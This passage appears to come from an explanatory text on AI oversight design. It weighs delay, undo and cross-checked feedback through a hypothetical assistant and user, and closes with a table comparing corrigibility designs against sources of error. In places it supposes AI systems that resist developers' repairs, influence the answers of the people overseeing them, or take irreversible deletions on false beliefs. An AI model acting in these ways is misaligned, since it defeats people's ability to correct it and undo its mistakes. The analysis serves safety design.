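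Delay helps against slips, passing moods and missing facts that somebody is likely to discover, but not against a bias that will be just as strong next week. It can also do harm when time matters, for example if Alice wants to block a payment to a fraudster. If Rob used its own beliefs to decide which actions to delay, it might erase the photos immediately, because it too thinks a backup exists and so erasing them is reversible. A safer rule would delay every permanent deletion, whatever Rob believes about its consequences.

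A second opinion works best if it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. If each of three people is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that everyone asked shares a false belief, the majority is wrong about 7.7% of the time, and asking eleven people only reduces that to about 5%. Alice's brother would not be much use if he knew about the backup only from her. Rob would learn more by trying to restore one photo. If this test caught nine in ten of the failures that the delay had missed, the average loss from mistakes would fall from 2 per order to 0.2.

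Developers also use delay in practice. Hudson describes them training a model towards the behaviour they want, correcting major problems before release and repairing rarer ones afterwards. This works only while models accept the repairs or cannot resist them. Developers can withhold a model from the public without its agreement, but they need tests that reveal the problem.

The table compares the designs on four sources of error. None of the designs handles people who answer in their own interest. Designers would need strategyproof methods to handle them.

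| Design | Careless answers | Biased or misinformed answers | Answers the AI has influenced | Designers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked utilities | Still defers | Still defers, and carries out the mistake | Prevents lies but not selective truths | Still defers with a wrong task utility, if the higher ones are accurate |
| Corrigibility transformation | Accepts a mistaken update | Accepts a mistaken update | No protection | People can replace a wrong goal, if they act before the harm is done |
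| One-round assistance | Tolerates little noise if the prior is badly wrong | No protection | No protection | Overcomes a wrong prior, if the person knows the convention |
| Incomplete preferences with priority for shutdown | Does not mistake hard choices for carelessness | No protection | No protection | Shutdown still outranks a wrong task utility |
| Acting on a rough model of present wishes | Errors about details matter less | Warns the person if the AI knows better | Avoids manipulation it expects her to reject | Fails if the learned behaviour breaks down in new situations |
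| Cross-checked feedback | Errors average out | Helps if the sources make different mistakes | Decoupling helps if tampering affects all answers equally | Fails if too many sources are wrong |
| Delay and undo | Gives people time to notice | Helps if the truth comes out in time | Helps if the influence fades in time | Gives people time to stop a faulty AI |
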